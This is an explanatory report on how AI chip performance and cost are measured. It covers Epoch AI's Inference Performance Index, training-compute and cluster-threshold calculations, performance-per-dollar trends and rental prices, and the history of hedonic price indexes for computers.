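Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index on November 9, 2026 to deal with this problem for inference. The index, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), combines a chip's arithmetic speed, its memory and the communication between chips to estimate how much work the chip can do on a fixed workload. It expresses the result in GB300-equivalents, a unit named after a recent Nvidia chip.

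In the modelled agentic workload, a model carries out a long task in many steps, reading files and using tools along the way. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that a GB300 provides about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on this workload. The GB300's 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times the H100's.

A simplified example shows how a modest improvement in memory can produce such a large gain. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, so it takes up 600 GB. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, which leaves 40 GB for the text the agents are working on. If each agent needs 5 GB, the eight chips can serve eight agents at once. Eight GB300s have about 2,300 GB, which leaves 1,700 GB, enough for 340 agents. Memory per chip rose 3.6-fold, but room for agents rose more than 40-fold because the model takes up a fixed amount.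 Real systems also need enough speed to serve all those agents, so the number they can serve may rise by less than this.

Communication between chips matters because a large model has to be split across several of them, and they exchange results for every token. Nvidia sells almost the same chip in groups of eight, as the B300 HGX, and in groups of 72, as the GB300 NVL72. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index gives each chip in the larger group about 1.9 times the capacity of one in the smaller group. Peak speed per chip would show almost no difference.

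Benchmark results confirm a large gap between chip generations. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 simultaneous agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a ratio of 41. The H200 has more memory than the H100, so this test shows an even larger advantage for the GB300 than the index does. The ratio per megawatt was about 24.

But the accuracy of a score per chip depends on its assumptions about how people use the chip. Operators can serve many users slowly or a few users quickly. Nexithon Technologies reports that Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system produced about 48,900 tokens per second with 1,536 simultaneous requests, or 32 per user. With five requests, it produced about 800 tokens per second in total, but 161 per user. Because total output differed by a factor of 61, an index needs a set minimum speed per user before it can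 rank chips, and a different minimum could change the ranking.

Software is even harder to account for. AMD's MI355X served one model at 192 tokens per second in February 2026 and at 3,660 in May. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) attributes this 19-fold increase to three changes in an open-source program, which required no new hardware. An index based on measured performance would have shown a sharp rise in world capacity over those three months, while one based on hardware specifications would have shown no change. Wing also cites a measurement in which a B200 was 4.4 times as fast in a group of 72 as in a group of eight, more than twice the advantage that the index gives the closely related B300. The chip and the workload were different, which is a reason to treat any single conversion rate with caution.

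Fast storage outside the chips can increase a server's output. In an eight-hour test that Nexithon Technologies describes, the companies WEKA and Nebius let a server save and reuse text it had already processed, and it produced 3.7 times as many tokens with the same eight chips.

Despite these limits, the index corrects a real error. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) applies it to Epoch AI's sales data, counting all chips sold to date. For the same chips over the same year, agentic capacity grew 4.6-fold, doubling every five and a half months, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold, doubling roughly every nine months. The 2.6-fold figure is close to the 2.5-fold growth of additions, as one would expect a few years after the surge.

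The choice of conversion can change a growth rate even when everyone agrees on the number of chips. Suppose a country has one million H100s and buys 100,000 GB300s. Its capacity rises by 25 percent in 8-bit speed and by 250 percent on the index. The index is the better guide to how many AI agents the country could run, but the 25 percent figure is closer to the growth in its training capacity.

Capacity for agents may grow without creating spare capacity. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply.

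### From world capacity to one training run

Forecasters who want to predict the next leading model need to know how much of the world's capacity goes into training it. That takes several more factors:

*training compute = installed capacity × developer's share × share used for the run × utilisation × time*

A training run of 10^26 operations is tiny compared with what the world's chips could do. At 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilisation, 15 million H100s could finish it in less than five hours. A developer who takes 100 days needs about 29,000 H100s, or 0.2 percent of the 15 million.

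The developer's share explains part of this, since the 20 to 30 percent used in 2025 was the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each company's share can also change quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown threefold a year. Both companies' spending has therefore grown faster than the industry's additions of computing power.

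Final training runs use only a minority of a developer's compute. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $2 billion going to serving models to users and $5 billion to research and training. Most of that $5 billion went into experiments and other development work rather than the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. A company can therefore train a much larger model without buying more chips, by running fewer experiments or serving fewer users for a few months.

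The largest training runs could outgrow the hardware supply because each used only a small share of the world's installed chips. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. If installed capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, the largest run's share of it nearly doubles annually. That share would take about six years to rise from 0.2 percent to 10 percent, or three and a half years from 1 percent. Installed capacity limits training compute, but the limit is too far above current runs to predict how much compute next year's model will use.

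### Thresholds for clusters

Governments can regulate large concentrations of chips even if they cannot observe individual training runs. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. The requirement applied to machines in a single data centre, connected by network links of more than 100 gigabits per second. At 40 percent of its maximum speed, such a cluster would take about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations, the order's reporting threshold for models.

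The order did not specify a number format for its threshold of 10^20 operations per second. Reaching it takes about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits and about 50,500 at 8 bits, or half that if Nvidia's doubled figures for sparse arithmetic count. In September 2024, xAI's Colossus 1 became the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's records, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. That was almost twice the threshold at 8 bits but 1 percent below it at 16 bits. The site had doubled in size by February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. At 16 bits, no site in Epoch AI's records reached the threshold while it was in force.

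A fixed threshold for clusters also covers more sites every year. The data centres that Liang describes, including those under construction, average up to 200,000 H100-equivalents, about twice the order's threshold at 16-bit precision. The order's threshold would now cover much of the industry's new construction, though it would have applied to almost nobody in 2024.

Proposals for international agreements use the same kinds of measures to impose stricter controls. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes hard caps of 10^20 operations per second on running an AI system and 10^27 operations on training one. A draft treaty published in 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets a much lower threshold and would place any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents under international monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $400,000, fit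 into two ordinary servers, and would need about 500 years to perform 10^26 operations. The threshold is that low because the treaty is also meant to stop small groups from doing research that makes training more efficient and from combining many unregistered clusters.

With a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, the conversion rate can determine whether owning a single machine is legal. The draft treaty converts chips to H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed. At 8-bit precision, a buyer could own up to 106 H20s or six GB300s. Converting by memory bandwidth would reduce the maximum to 13 H20s, and under the Inference Performance Index, a single GB300 would exceed the limit.

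## Computing performance per dollar

Price-performance is a chip's speed divided by its price. Nvidia's H100 can perform up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and cost about $26,000 in 2025, which works out to about 38 billion operations per second per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance grew by about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, a company can buy 49 percent more computing speed each year on the same hardware budget.

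Other analysts have published much slower rates, and some faster ones. Much of the disagreement comes from choices they make before fitting a trend.

### Which speed, which price and which chips

For the newest chips, measured performance per dollar depends heavily on which speed is used. Nvidia's GB300 performs 15,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers and 5,000 trillion with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP (speed times bit length) is either 60,000 or 40,000. Epoch AI seems to use the higher figure, since it puts the GB300 at roughly 200 times the performance of Nvidia's P100 from 2016, and 40,000 would give only about 120 times. Using the higher figure, the GB300 costs about $42,000 and has 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar. Using the 8-bit figure, it has only 1.55 times as much. For running AI agents, the advantage is about 15-fold, because one GB300 is equivalent to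 about 25 H100s on the Inference Performance Index.

Prices vary just as widely. Most AI chips have no list price, so analysts look for what customers paid, what the chip costs to rent, or what it cost to make. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that Nvidia keeps about 80 percent of the chip's price as gross margin, which implies a price of about $32,000. Computing speed per dollar is therefore five times higher when calculated from production cost than from purchase price. Purchase price is a better guide than production cost to what a company can afford, but a worse one to progress in manufacturing.

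Analysts usually adjust for inflation by dividing dollar amounts by a general price index. Epoch AI uses the US consumer price index, which raises its estimate of growth in performance per dollar from 45 percent a year to 49 percent. The 45 percent figure is the right one for a company whose budget is fixed in nominal dollars.

Analysts also have to decide whether to track the best chip, all chips on the market, or the chips people buy. Google's TPU v6e had the best performance per dollar in Epoch AI's data when it appeared in the third quarter of 2024, at 5.68 times that of an H100 at its 2025 price. It was still the best at the end of 2025, at 5.88 times, with the increase due entirely to the adjustment for inflation. The best chip therefore showed no progress over those five quarters, while the average for all the chips that companies bought more than doubled.

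### The 2022 study of 470 graphics processors

In 2022, Epoch AI combined two datasets to study 470 graphics processors that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021. It divided each chip's 32-bit speed by its price and fitted exponential trends to three groups of chips.

| Chips | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24–2.72 | 33% |
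| Used in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 years | 1.54–3.13 | 40% |
| Best performance per dollar in each month | 57 | 2.95 years | 2.54–3.52 | 26% |

Earlier estimates of the doubling time for graphics processors' performance per dollar ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years. Epoch AI considered about 2.5 years the most reliable figure and thought anything below two years implausible. The difference between machine-learning chips and the rest was not statistically significant. Epoch AI suspected that AI developers had started buying better chips, which would make the trend for their chips steeper even if the hardware improved no faster.

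The study's main weakness for AI is that it uses 32-bit speed, which leaves out tensor cores. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times the P100's launch price. Ordinary 32-bit speed has risen only somewhat more than the price, so a dollar buys little more of it than in 2016. Epoch AI finds that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 when performance is measured by TPP, or growth of about 49 percent a year over nine years.

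Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) still gives the older estimate, that computing performance per dollar doubles roughly every 2.5 years. Epoch AI's newer estimate is 1.7 years. Over a decade, performance per dollar would grow 16-fold at the older rate and 59-fold at the newer one.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 to 2025

The newer estimate covers 24 AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and the Chinese company Cambricon. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the combined performance of all the chips sold by the money spent on them:

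*performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)*

The result is an average weighted by spending, so a chip that accounts for half of spending gets half the weight. Epoch AI uses a single price for each chip over the whole period, except for the H100 and H200 line, which it prices at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025.

Errors in these prices directly affect the estimate of performance per dollar, because Epoch AI derives the unit numbers for Nvidia and AMD from revenue. If the price is 10 percent too high, spending is still correct, but the estimates of units and performance per dollar are about 9 percent too low.

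The next table applies the formula to the first and last quarters. Performance per dollar is relative to an H100 at its 2025 price, and spending is in billions of 2025 dollars. Multiplying the two gives each chip's contribution to total performance.

| Quarter | Chip | Performance per dollar | Spending | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | A100 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| | H100 and H200 | 0.80 | 1.83 | 1.46 |
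| | Other | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.52 |
| | **All chips** | **0.92** | **3.78** | **3.47** |
| 2025 Q4 | H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| | GB200 | 1.76 | 15.51 | 27.30 |
| | GB300 | 2.33 | 32.03 | 74.63 |
| | Trainium2 | 4.38 | 1.34 | 5.87 |
| | TPU v6e | 5.88 | 1.63 | 9.58 |
| | Other | 2.42 | 9.00 | 21.78 |
| | **All chips** | **2.32** | **60.12** | **139.77** |

An unweighted average of the six rows for the last quarter would be 2.96, because it would count the TPU v6e as much as the GB300, even though buyers spent about 20 times as much on the GB300.

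Performance per dollar rose from 0.917 to 2.325, or 2.54-fold, in the 11 quarters between the two dates. That is 2.75 years, so the annual growth factor is

*2.54^(1/2.75) ≈ 1.40*

The endpoints therefore give growth of 40 percent a year, compared with Epoch AI's 49 percent. Both figures are correct. They differ because Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithms of all 12 quarterly values, which do not lie near a line. The values stayed between 0.87 and 0.98 until mid-2024, climbed to 2.27 by the third quarter of 2025, and then rose by only 2 percent in the final quarter. The fitted line starts at 0.71, well below the actual starting value, and ends at 2.14, so it is steeper than a line between the endpoints. Performance per dollar was also unusually high in the first quarter, because Google's chips and others in the "Other" group accounted for almost a third of spending. Starting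 one quarter later raises the endpoint estimate from 40 to 48 percent.

Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for annual growth in performance per dollar is 36 to 66 percent, or a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years. No single rate describes the period well, because growth was about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Blackwell's share of spending rose from zero in the third quarter of 2024 to 47 percent two quarters later and 79 percent at the end of 2025. The H100's performance per dollar improved by only 25 percent over the whole period, so most of the growth came from buyers switching chips. With that switch nearly complete, further growth depends mainly on the price and speed of the next generation.

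The GB300's 4-bit speed is one of two other features of the data that make the recent surge look larger. Counting that chip at its 8-bit speed lowers the fitted growth rate from 49 to about 40 percent a year, and the endpoint rate from 40 to 31 percent. The lower rates are more relevant to training, which developers still mostly do in formats longer than 4 bits.

The H20, Nvidia's slower chip for China, had about a third of the H100's performance per dollar and accounted for more than 10 percent of spending in early 2025. Leaving it out would raise the average for that quarter from 1.60 to 1.75. By the end of the year it had disappeared from the data, which raised the average without any improvement in technology.

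### Why Nvidia's chips look expensive

According to Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e delivered 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 at the end of 2025. Amazon's Trainium2 also delivered far more per dollar than the GB300. Much of the difference arises because the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit, while Google and Amazon design their own chips.

Nvidia sells its chips to other companies, so the price includes its margin. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) puts that margin at 75 percent of sales for the company as a whole. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres and pay partners to produce them. Epoch AI values these chips at what Google and Amazon pay. For Google's TPUs, it estimates that amount by adding the margin of Google's partner Broadcom to the cost of the components. It excludes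 the profit Google and Amazon make from renting the chips out.

Nvidia's hardware looks much better when valued at production cost instead of selling price. The B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so at its production cost of $6,400 it would score about 9.2 on Epoch AI's scale, compared with 5.9 for the TPU v6e. This comparison favours Nvidia because the TPU's price still includes Broadcom's margin, but it shows that the TPU's advantage in the table doesn't prove its technology is better.

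Margins also affect the trend over time. If Nvidia accepted a margin of 60 percent on the B200 instead of 80 percent, the price would fall from $32,000 to $16,000 and performance per dollar would double. Competition could produce a jump that a forecaster might mistake for faster technical progress. Such gains could not continue for long, because a company can cut its margin only so far.

A shift in purchases has a similar effect. If buyers had moved 10 percent of their spending in the last quarter of 2025 from the GB300 to the TPU v6e, average performance per dollar would have been 15 percent higher, with the same chips at the same prices.

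Google has begun to sell TPUs to other companies, which makes it harder to justify valuing them at procurement cost. Epoch AI considers that basis fair while Google is the only direct customer, but expects this to change in 2026 with sales to customers such as Anthropic. A customer's price includes Google's margin as well as Broadcom's, so the same TPU can have different performance per dollar depending on whether Google keeps it or sells it.

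### Rental prices and memory costs in 2026

Many AI developers rent chips instead of buying them. A rental price covers electricity, buildings, networking and the provider's profit as well as the chip, and it changes with demand long after the chip was built. For a renter, the natural measure is operations per dollar:

*operations per dollar = operations per hour / rental price per hour*

An H100 performs 3.56 × 10^18 operations per hour at its 16-bit peak. The table combines that figure with two price series from *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. The composite index is a weighted average of prices across the rental market, with the most weight on large cloud companies. The last column uses the midpoint of the range for one-year contracts.

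| Period | Composite index | One-year contract | Peak operations per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 | 1.2 × 10^18 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 | 1.8 × 10^18 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 | 2.1 × 10^18 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 | 1.5 × 10^18 |

By October 2025, the one-year rental price of an H100 had fallen 43 percent since late 2023, while the purchase price that Epoch AI uses fell only 13 percent between 2023 and 2025. The rental price then rose 38 percent in five months, from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, which cut a renter's operations per dollar by 28 percent. A training run of 10^26 operations at 40 percent utilisation takes about 70 million H100-hours, so its cost would have risen from about $119 million to $165 million.

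The composite index shows none of this increase. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that providers raise their posted prices for short-term rentals when all their chips are in use, but adjust them only occasionally. By early 2026 they had no short-term capacity left, so customers could not actually rent at the posted price. Contract prices, which buyers and sellers negotiate privately, responded much sooner. SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage mainly to demand for AI agents and media generation. Before late 2025, most of the industry had expected H100 rents to fall as Blackwell chips became available.

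The gap between advertised and actual prices persisted. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of transactions at specialised cloud companies was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Performance per dollar would be 22 percent lower if calculated from the advertised price instead of the transaction index.

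Memory became more expensive at the same time. According to SemiAnalysis, contract prices for two common types of computer memory were on track in the first quarter of 2026 to reach four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen, and some operators delayed or cancelled new installations, which limited supply and tightened the rental market further.

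AI chips are especially exposed to such increases. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025. Nvidia's B200 contains about $2,900 of high-bandwidth memory. If that cost doubled and Nvidia passed on only the extra $2,900, the chip's price would rise 9 percent, from $32,000 to $34,900. If Nvidia kept its margin at 80 percent, the price would rise 45 percent, to $46,500.

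Fortune reported in August that many Nvidia servers shipped from early 2027 would cost over 15 percent more because of memory. A 15 percent increase reduces performance per dollar by 13 percent. If performance per dollar would otherwise grow 49 percent a year, a single increase of this size lowers growth to about 30 percent for that year and delays the trend by about four months. Growth would stay at about 30 percent if a similar increase happened every year.

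Performance per dollar could appear stable in Epoch AI's data even when buyers of complete servers are getting less for their money. Epoch AI prices the chip module but not the rest of the server, where much of the ordinary memory sits. It also keeps one price for nearly every chip.

Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that the cost of renting AI chips rose during 2026 while the price of AI output fell. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply, which could reverse part of the rise in rents. Rental prices are useful for planning the next training run, but a few months of them are weak evidence of the long-term trend in hardware performance per dollar.

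### Budgets and legal limits

Performance per dollar is the right measure for estimating when a given amount of hardware will become affordable. If it grows 49 percent a year, the cost of a fixed amount of computing speed falls by a third annually and by 90 percent in a little under six years. Companies with a tenth of the budget could then buy a system that only the largest companies can buy today, if they can get the chips and electricity.

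A forecast based on performance per dollar also needs a forecast of spending. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold from early 2023 to the end of 2025, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the computing power sold per quarter rose 40-fold. On a logarithmic scale, performance per dollar accounts for only 25 percent of that growth. An error in the spending forecast can therefore easily outweigh any disagreement over whether performance per dollar grows by 40 or 49 percent a year.

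Lawmakers would find performance per dollar even harder to use. A laboratory can measure a chip's TPP before export, but the price depends on the customer, the size of the order and the date. Two purchases of the same chip could fall on different sides of a legal limit because one buyer negotiated a discount. A seller could also easily bring a chip below the limit by raising its price.

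## How statistical offices adjust computer prices for quality

Statistical offices had to measure the price of computing long before anyone sold AI chips. They use price indexes, called deflators, to convert spending into quantities. If businesses spend 10 percent more on computers while computer prices fall 20 percent, they get 37.5 percent more computing. To build a deflator for computers, statisticians have to decide what counts as the same product in two years. If a new computer costs the same as last year's but does twice as much, they have to decide whether the price has halved.

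In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects prices and publishes the consumer price index (CPI) and the producer price index (PPI). The Bureau of Economic Analysis uses these and other indexes to calculate real GDP, the economy's output adjusted for inflation.

### Two ways to hold quality constant

To build a matched-model index, statisticians record the price of the same model in two periods and average the changes over all the models on sale in both. A better new model affects the index only if it forces down the prices of older ones.

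A hedonic index also uses the prices of models on sale in only one period. Statisticians estimate a regression such as

*ln p = a + b × ln(speed) + d × T*

where p is the price and T is 0 in the first year and 1 in the second. If other characteristics matter, each gets its own term and its own b. The coefficient b measures how much more buyers pay for a faster machine at a given date. The coefficient d measures how much the price of a machine with a given speed changed between the two years, so the price index for the second year is e^d times that for the first.

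Here is a hypothetical market with three computers:

| Model | Speed | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | $600 | – |
| B | 200 | $900 | $600 |
| C | 400 | – | $900 |

In each year, twice the speed costs 1.5 times as much, so b is ln 1.5 / ln 2, or 0.585. The price of a computer with a speed of 200 fell from $900 to $600, so d is ln(600/900), or −0.405. Since e^−0.405 is 0.67, the hedonic index falls by a third. The matched-model index also falls by a third, because B is the only model on sale in both years.

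The quality-adjusted price has therefore not halved, even though C costs what B used to cost and is twice as fast. It would have halved only if buyers paid twice as much for twice the speed (b = 1). Performance per dollar builds in that assumption, because a chip with twice the speed counts as two of the slower chips, whatever buyers would pay for it.

If the manufacturer leaves B at $900 in the second year, the matched-model index shows no change. A hedonic regression on all four prices also shows no change, because B's unchanged price lowers b to 0.29 and raises d to zero. But if the statistician uses only the prices of newly introduced models (A and B in the first year, C in the second), the hedonic index again falls by a third. A hedonic index therefore avoids distortion from outdated prices only if the statistician excludes them from the regression.

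### From cars to mainframes

Agricultural economists were using regressions to relate prices to quality in the late 1920s, when F. V. Waugh studied vegetables on Boston's wholesale market. The method's name, "hedonic", came from later work on cars. In the 1930s the Bureau of Labor Statistics compared car prices by brand name, regardless of what the car included. For one leading make, the list prices of comparable body types fell by 9 to 16 percent between 1925 and 1935. Over that decade its horsepower rose from 20 to 90, and the list price came to include more than $100 of equipment previously sold separately. The official index for that make still rose by 45 percent.

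These figures come from Court's *Hedonic Price Indexes With Automotive Examples* (1939). Court worked for the Automobile Manufacturers Association, which had an interest in showing that cars had become cheaper. He proposed that statisticians either estimate the value of each specification in a base year and use those values to price cars from other years, or pool the cars from two years in one regression and add a variable for time, as in the equation above. He called the method hedonic because it related a car's price to the car's contribution to its buyer's welfare and happiness.

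Court tried the pooled version with weight, wheelbase and horsepower as the specifications. The price of a car with given specifications fell by 12.4 percent a year from 1920 to 1925 and by about 7 percent a year over the next decade, then rose by 2.5 percent a year from 1937 to 1939. He warned that these specifications were inadequate. Buyers didn't want weight for its own sake, for example, but heavier cars were usually larger and more comfortable.

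Louis Bean, an economic adviser at the Agricultural Adjustment Administration, criticized the idea in comments printed with Court's paper. He wrote that only a "non-existent National Association of Experts in Multiple Correlation" would sponsor such an index. He argued that buyers expect more as cars improve, so a 1939 car might satisfy a 1939 buyer no more than a 1919 car had satisfied a 1919 buyer. He also pointed out that specifications tend to rise together, which makes it hard to isolate the value of any one of them.

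Bean's second objection lasted longer. In *Hedonic Price Indexes for Automobiles*, Griliches (1961) applied the method to American sedans from 1937 to 1960 and found that the result depended heavily on which year's values he used. The CPI for cars rose 31 percent between 1950 and 1960. Quality-adjusted prices for the three leading low-priced makes fell 18 percent if he valued improvements at 1950 prices, but rose 14 percent at 1960 prices. Extra horsepower was expensive in 1950 and became much cheaper once V-8 engines were common. At 1950 values, a V-8 made a car worth about 15 percent more, but it actually added only about 5 percent to the price.

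Griliches also checked whether manufacturers' list prices reflected anything buyers cared about. The prices of one-year-old used cars, which manufacturers do not set, gave roughly similar values for the main specifications. He still did not recommend the method for routine use in official indexes, but he thought it could show how large the indexes' error might be and which specifications price collectors should track.

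The method suited computers better than cars, since buyers wanted computers mainly for a few measurable abilities. Chow's 1967 study *Technological Change and the Demand for Computers* found that quality-adjusted mainframe prices fell by 21 percent a year between 1960 and 1965, according to Landefeld and Grimm's 2000 survey, *A Note on the Impact of Hedonics and Computers on Real GDP*. The US national accounts ignored such declines until 1985 because the Bureau of Economic Analysis assumed that computer prices never changed. If a business bought a much faster machine for the same money, the bureau recorded no increase in the amount of computing equipment bought.

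The bureau ended this practice in December 1985 with an index it had developed with IBM. *BEA Deflators for Information and Communications Technology Goods and Services* (Strassner and Wasshausen, 2021) describes the method. Researchers estimated separate regressions for processors, disk drives, printers, displays and tape drives, using characteristics such as speed and memory. They kept the actual price of any model on sale in the base year. For other models, they used the regression to estimate what the model would have cost that year. The index initially covered 1972 to 1984, and the bureau later extended its computer prices back to 1959.

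### Cost to make or value to the user

Economists disagreed about what "quality" should mean in such an index. Edward Denison favoured measuring it by production cost, so that two machines represent the same amount of capital if they would cost the same to make at the same date. A design improvement that doesn't raise production cost then adds nothing to the quantity of capital, and its benefit appears as higher productivity among the firms that use the machines. Other economists measured quality by what the machine does for its user. Jack Triplett argued that production cost suits an index of an industry's output, while user value suits an index of the inputs a buyer uses.

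The choice of method can determine whether the measured price rises or falls. Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to make and sells for about $32,000. Suppose a successor is twice as fast, costs $1,000 more to make and sells for $42,000. If statisticians value the improvement at its production cost, they subtract $1,000 from the new price and find that prices rose by 28 percent. If they count the new chip as two old ones, they find that prices fell by 34 percent.

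Statisticians adjust for quality using whatever information they can get. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index (PPI)* describes production cost as the normal basis for quality adjustment in the PPI. The bureau asks the manufacturer how a change in the product affected its production cost. When manufacturers can't or won't answer, the bureau can use a hedonic model instead, and it has done so mainly for computers. These models can include variables that have little to do with performance. The bureau's *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index* describes variables for individual companies, meant to capture effects such as name recognition, buyer loyalty and warranties.

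User value is also hard to measure. According to *Reassessing the US Quality Adjustment to Computer Prices*, hedonic indexes exaggerated the fall in personal computer prices before 2000. Buyers expected software to become more demanding, so they bought more memory and speed than they could use at the time. The regressions behind the indexes treated all of that capacity as immediately valuable, although buyers had bought some of it only as a precaution.

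Regression results can also differ for the same products. Landefeld and Grimm list one estimate that mainframe prices fell 14 percent a year between 1972 and 1984 and another that they fell 19 percent a year. Over 12 years, the slower decline leaves prices at 16 percent of their starting level and the faster one at 8 percent. A dollar would therefore have bought about twice as much computing in 1984 under the second estimate as under the first.

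In 2002 a US National Academies panel chaired by Charles Schultze considered how far the CPI should rely on hedonic methods. An earlier commission had estimated that the CPI overstated increases in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points a year, partly because it missed improvements in quality. According to *Price Hedonics*, the Schultze panel called hedonic methods the "most promising approach" to explicit quality adjustment and wanted more research on them, but advised against expanding their use in the CPI right away. The panel worried about the index's public credibility and noted that researchers had little experience using them across many kinds of goods.

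This advice mattered a great deal because products change constantly. *At What Price?* (2002), the National Research Council panel's report, states that each year price collectors had to replace about 30 percent of the CPI items they had meant to keep. In about a third of these cases, they judged that the new item needed a quality adjustment. Replacements also had a disproportionately large effect on measured inflation.

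### Falling computer prices in real GDP

Even a perfect computer price index can distort real GDP if statisticians combine it badly with other prices. To measure the growth of total output, they have to add up computers, haircuts and everything else, and they use prices as weights. The result depends on the year from which they take those prices:

*Laspeyres = sum of (old prices × new quantities) / sum of (old prices × old quantities)*

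*Paasche = sum of (new prices × new quantities) / sum of (new prices × old quantities)*

*Fisher = square root of (Laspeyres × Paasche)*

Suppose an economy spends $10 on computing and $90 on everything else every year. The price of computing halves each year, so buyers get twice as much of it, and nothing else changes.

| Method | Growth over one year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres, fixed prices of the starting year | 10% | 310% |
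| Paasche, fixed prices of the final year | 5% | 11% |
| Fisher, calculated each year and chained | 8% | 44% |

After five years the economy has 32 times as much computing. That computing is worth $320 at the starting year's price, more than three times the value of all other output, even though buyers still spend a tenth of their money on it. A chained index avoids this overweighting by calculating growth between each year and the next with those two years' prices, then multiplying the results.

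The US Bureau of Economic Analysis replaced fixed weights with a chained Fisher index in January 1996. The change lowered measured growth in the expansion from 1991 to 1995 by half a percentage point a year. Falling computer prices accounted for about three fifths of this reduction, according to Landefeld and Grimm. The new weights therefore offset some of the measured growth that the bureau's hedonic index had added.

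Around 2000, these methods became part of a debate over whether the US economy was really outgrowing Europe's. Most European statistical offices did not use hedonic computer indexes, so some observers suspected that measurement explained part of the American boom. Landefeld and Grimm, defending their own agency's methods, replied that US growth had risen from 2.8 percent a year in 1973–95 to 4.2 percent in 1995–99. Computers and software contributed 0.44 percentage points of the 1.37-point increase, or about a third. The hedonic index covered both periods, so a change of method could not explain even that third.

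They also warned against simply putting the American index into European accounts. Most other countries still used fixed weights, which would have exaggerated the index's effect. And a country that imports its computers gains little measured GDP when computer prices fall, because real investment and real imports rise by similar amounts and statisticians subtract imports when calculating GDP.

Their best defence of the hedonic index was a comparison with a careful matched-model index. Between late 1994 and late 1998, desktop computer prices fell 31.0 percent a year by one method and 30.6 percent by the other. Manufacturers at that time cut the price of Pentium computers when the Pentium II arrived, as the maker of computer B did in the first version of the example. The two methods had agreed less closely between 1989 and 1992. *Econometric Estimates of Price Indexes for Personal Computers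 in the 1990s*, by Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport, found that prices in that period fell about 20 percent a year with matched models, compared with 32 percent for desktops and 24 percent for mobile computers with hedonic regressions.

### Why the microprocessor index stopped falling

A decade later, the two methods gave completely different results. *A New Approach for Quality Adjusting PPI Microprocessors* (Sawyer and So, 2017) reports that the producer price index (PPI) for microprocessors, the main processors of computers, fell by almost 34 percent a year between 2000 and 2009 but by only about 6 percent a year after that. Economists use chip prices as a sign of how fast the technology is improving, so the slower decline suggested that progress had nearly stopped.

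*How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) traced most of the slowdown to a change in pricing at Intel, the dominant manufacturer. Intel cut list prices within a year of introduction for all the desktop processors it launched in 2000 and 2001, about 60 percent of those from 2004 to 2009, and only about 20 percent of those from 2010 to 2012. A matched-model index stops falling when the prices of existing chips stay flat, however good the new chips are.

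Nobody outside Intel knows why the list prices of its older chips stopped changing. Intel may have kept charging the same for them, or it may have given large customers discounts that never appeared on the list. Either way, the PPI must have been wrong. The list prices of new chips fell by 11 percent a year between 2000 and 2013, while their performance kept rising, by 29 percent a year from 2004, so the price of a given quality must have been falling quickly.

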